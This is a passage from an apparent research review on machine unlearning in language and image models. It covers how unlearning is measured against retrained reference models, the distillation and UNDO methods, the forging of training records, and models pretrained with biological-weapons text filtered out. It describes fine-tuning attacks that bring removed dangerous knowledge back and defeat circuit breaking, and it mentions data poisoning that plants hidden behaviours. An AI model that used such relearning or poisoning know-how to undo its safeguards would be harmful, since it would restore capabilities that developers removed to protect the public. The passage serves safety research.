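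None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to the noise floor. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent, with or without added training on the retain set, moved farther from the retrained model as unlearning went on. IHL had scored almost perfectly on forget quality for 20 authors, but in the published examples its model only repeated the word "the".

The same thing happened with image generators that were made to forget a painter's style. The usual measure is the share of images that a classifier no longer assigns to the painter. Every distance in the table is measured from a model retrained without that style. For images, Cho and colleagues approximate FADE using the models' errors in removing noise, so these distances are not comparable with those for text.

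| Model | Monet: style avoided | Monet: distance | Van Gogh: style avoided | Van Gogh: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 88% | 149.2 |

All four methods left the model farther from the retrained model than the original was. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models produced images in a wrong but consistent style, with wavy patterns in brown and blue. EDiff and ESD produced images with no particular style. An outsider who noticed that this happened only for certain painters could work out what the developer had removed.

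An unlearned model can be farther from the retrained model than the original is and still reveal less. Suppose the retrained model guesses a private fact correctly 5% of the time and the original gives it 95% of the time. If all other answers count as one group, the FADE between them is 5.3. Suppose instead that unlearning makes the model refuse 99.99% of the time, while the retrained model refuses once in 10,000 tries. Counting only refusals and other answers, that FADE is 18.4, more than three times as large, although the unlearned model almost never reveals the fact. FADE therefore suits a developer who has promised to remove the influence of the data, but it is a poor measure for one who only wants to keep the fact secret.

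### What the word "unlearning" should promise

The dispute over terminology centres on these two aims. Yoon and colleagues start from the definition above, which requires a precisely specified forget set and a comparison with a model retrained without it. Both requirements concern data, so the definition does not depend on whether an answer is desirable.

Many projects described as unlearning start from a policy about what a model should do, and the training data can't determine what that policy should cover. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether that includes general chemistry. Similarly, if the model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, the developer has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital.

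Yoon and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that a model's failure to answer questions about the forget set doesn't prove that the data's influence is gone. Their main example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model could refuse every one of those problems and still keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the solutions lacks that skill, a properly unlearned model must lack it too, even if that makes it less useful. Data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to create a hidden behaviour, is a clearer case because the planted examples are not meant to be memorised. The paper cites experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

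From these premises they conclude that "machine unlearning" should mean producing a model at least approximately indistinguishable from a retrained one. Papers that claim unlearning should name their reference model, explain how they obtained it and report the distance to it. They should also use new problems to test skills that the forget set may have taught, and check whether harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. Including a retrained model in a benchmark doesn't ensure that every result is compared with it. Yoon and colleagues note that some later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out its retrained model. MUSE, another benchmark, uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks but counts lower scores as better when it tests for memorised text.

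The strongest objection comes from work on dangerous abilities, where no exact forget set exists. Knowledge useful for making a weapon may be spread across textbooks, news reports and research papers that are mostly harmless. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a forget set of examples that demonstrate the unwanted ability. These examples need not come from the training data, so retraining without them could leave the model unchanged.

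Even with a good forget set, a model retrained without it may still have the ability that unlearning was meant to remove. Suppose 1,000 training documents explain a dangerous procedure and the developer finds 900 of them. A model retrained without those 900 can learn the procedure from the other 100, so an unlearned model that matches it perfectly could still be dangerous.

Yoon and colleagues accept this, but reply that a model may use whatever it learns from the remaining data. A developer who wants it to withhold that information anyway is setting a policy, which they say needs a different name and test. They respond similarly to the complaint that a retrained model may invent facts, since their definition guarantees only the removal of influence. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier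 came with a stated guarantee.

For a privacy request or a copyright dispute, the case for comparing against a model retrained without the data is convincing, because the request concerns particular data, and a model that only refuses to answer is still influenced by it. For dangerous abilities, the retrained model can be the wrong target, since a developer may reasonably want the model to know less than the retrained one does. Naming the reference model is useful in both situations. For example, a reported drop of 40 points from the original model's score is clear whatever the method is called.

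### Matching the answers but not the weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether behaving like a retrained model is enough. In one experiment, they trained a small language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the ability to remove was Korean. A second model, trained only on the English text, served as the retrained model. (Their paper calls the original model the "reference model" and the retrained one the "oracle".) In another experiment, the models learned arithmetic, and the ability to remove was multiplication and division.

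They then trained the original model to copy the retrained model's output probabilities on both the forget set and the retain set, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Few unlearning methods could match a retrained model this closely. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same outputs. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates.

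During fine-tuning, the original model that had been trained to copy the retrained one regained the ability much faster than the retrained model learned it. The copy that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the retrained model did. The two copies gave nearly the same answers before fine-tuning, so the difference must come from what the original model's weights still contained. A comparison based only on answers, such as FADE, would have rated both copies as almost perfect on these prompts.

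The experiment also improves the relearning tests described earlier. Any model can learn the forget set when trained on it, so recovery alone doesn't show that the unlearned model kept any of that knowledge. Recovery is evidence of remaining knowledge only if the unlearned model learns the set faster than the retrained model does.

If copying answers into new weights doesn't transfer the hidden ability, a developer can first apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a randomly initialized model to copy the unlearned model's answers. Lee and colleagues did this with three methods, including RMU. The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a retrained model. The result depended on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU damaged addition and subtraction more than the best method did and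 left more of the unwanted ability, and its copy was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh copy is expensive, so they also tried a partial version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by training it to copy its undamaged self:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, while $\alpha = 1$ discards the old weights completely. More damage made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, for 60–80% of the computing cost. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to sort all of it.

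The method worked less well on a realistic model. When Lee and colleagues removed WMDP knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, relearning it became harder, but the average score on general knowledge fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

### Why weights can't prove what data a model saw

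Comparing answers may not be enough to test unlearning. Thudi and colleagues argue that comparing the models' weights fails too, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

At each training step, a model learns from the average gradient of a minibatch, a small group of examples. Many different minibatches have nearly the same average gradient. If someone asks a developer to delete one example, the developer can look up every step that used it and, for each, search for a replacement minibatch that omits the example but changes the weights almost identically. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited training record then describes a plausible way to reach the same model from the remaining data, even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

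Larger minibatches make forging easier, because averages over more examples vary less. An average over 1,000 examples typically varies about 1/32 as much as a single example. Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled random minibatches of 1,000 and kept the closest match, which reproduced individual training steps with an error of about one millionth. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

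They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, not of the weights, so an auditor would have to verify that procedure. Their experiment reproduced only single steps in a tiny network, and a stricter auditor might reject errors of this size. Forging also doesn't make a model forget anything. A chatbot that recites someone's address still exposes it, even if a contrived choice of other data could have produced the same weights.

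The definition based on distributions resolves part of the objection. It compares unlearning with a fixed training procedure that picks minibatches at random, which would almost never pick the forged ones. This sets a goal for unlearning, but verifying that a developer met it still requires access to the process, because an outsider who has only the weights can't check which procedure the developer followed.

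### When retraining costs too much

When retraining a model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it represents. If the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the data, or use the last checkpoint from before the data appeared. The checkpoint requires no extra training, but it lacks everything the model learned afterwards, so a distance from it combines the effect of the forget set with that of all other later training.

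Another substitute is to experiment on small models. Lee and colleagues were able to retrain a model from scratch without the data because theirs had only 100 million parameters. Their result shows that a model can match the retrained model's answers and still keep the ability in its weights, but it doesn't establish how fast a model a thousand times larger would relearn that ability.

Fictional data, as in TOFU, allows the comparison to be made on larger models with little compute. It also makes the task unusually tidy, since the model learns every fact about an author in one short stage of training and sees it nowhere else. Maini and colleagues point out that real requests are harder because someone first has to find the relevant data. The benchmark also tests only whether a model forgets everything about a person, not whether it forgets one fact or a behaviour.

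For dangerous knowledge, the closest substitute for a model that never saw the data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A gentler version ran flagged documents from the final stage through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The researchers don't study unlearning, but they offer the models for testing unlearning methods.

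These models give a better estimate of how a model without the knowledge would score on a test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without any of the dangerous knowledge. Researchers usually treat 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing, but unlearning that pushes a model down to that level may have gone too far. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868.

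On these questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but a model treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text, scored lower still. By score alone, circuit breaking worked better than never training on the data. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological weapons, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

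The filtered models have limits as reference models. The filters deliberately removed too much, including harmless biology, so a model retrained without a narrower forget set would probably know more. The filters may also have missed some relevant documents. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice because the researchers kept the total amount of training the same. Measuring a noise floor would require several filtered models that differ only in random seed, each needing a full pretraining run.

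The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model can use such a passage without having trained on the data, so an unlearned model that matched the filtered models would answer these questions too. Circuit breaking prevented models from answering this way, and adding it to a filtered model combined the protections of both methods. The two methods, whether used separately or together, failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.
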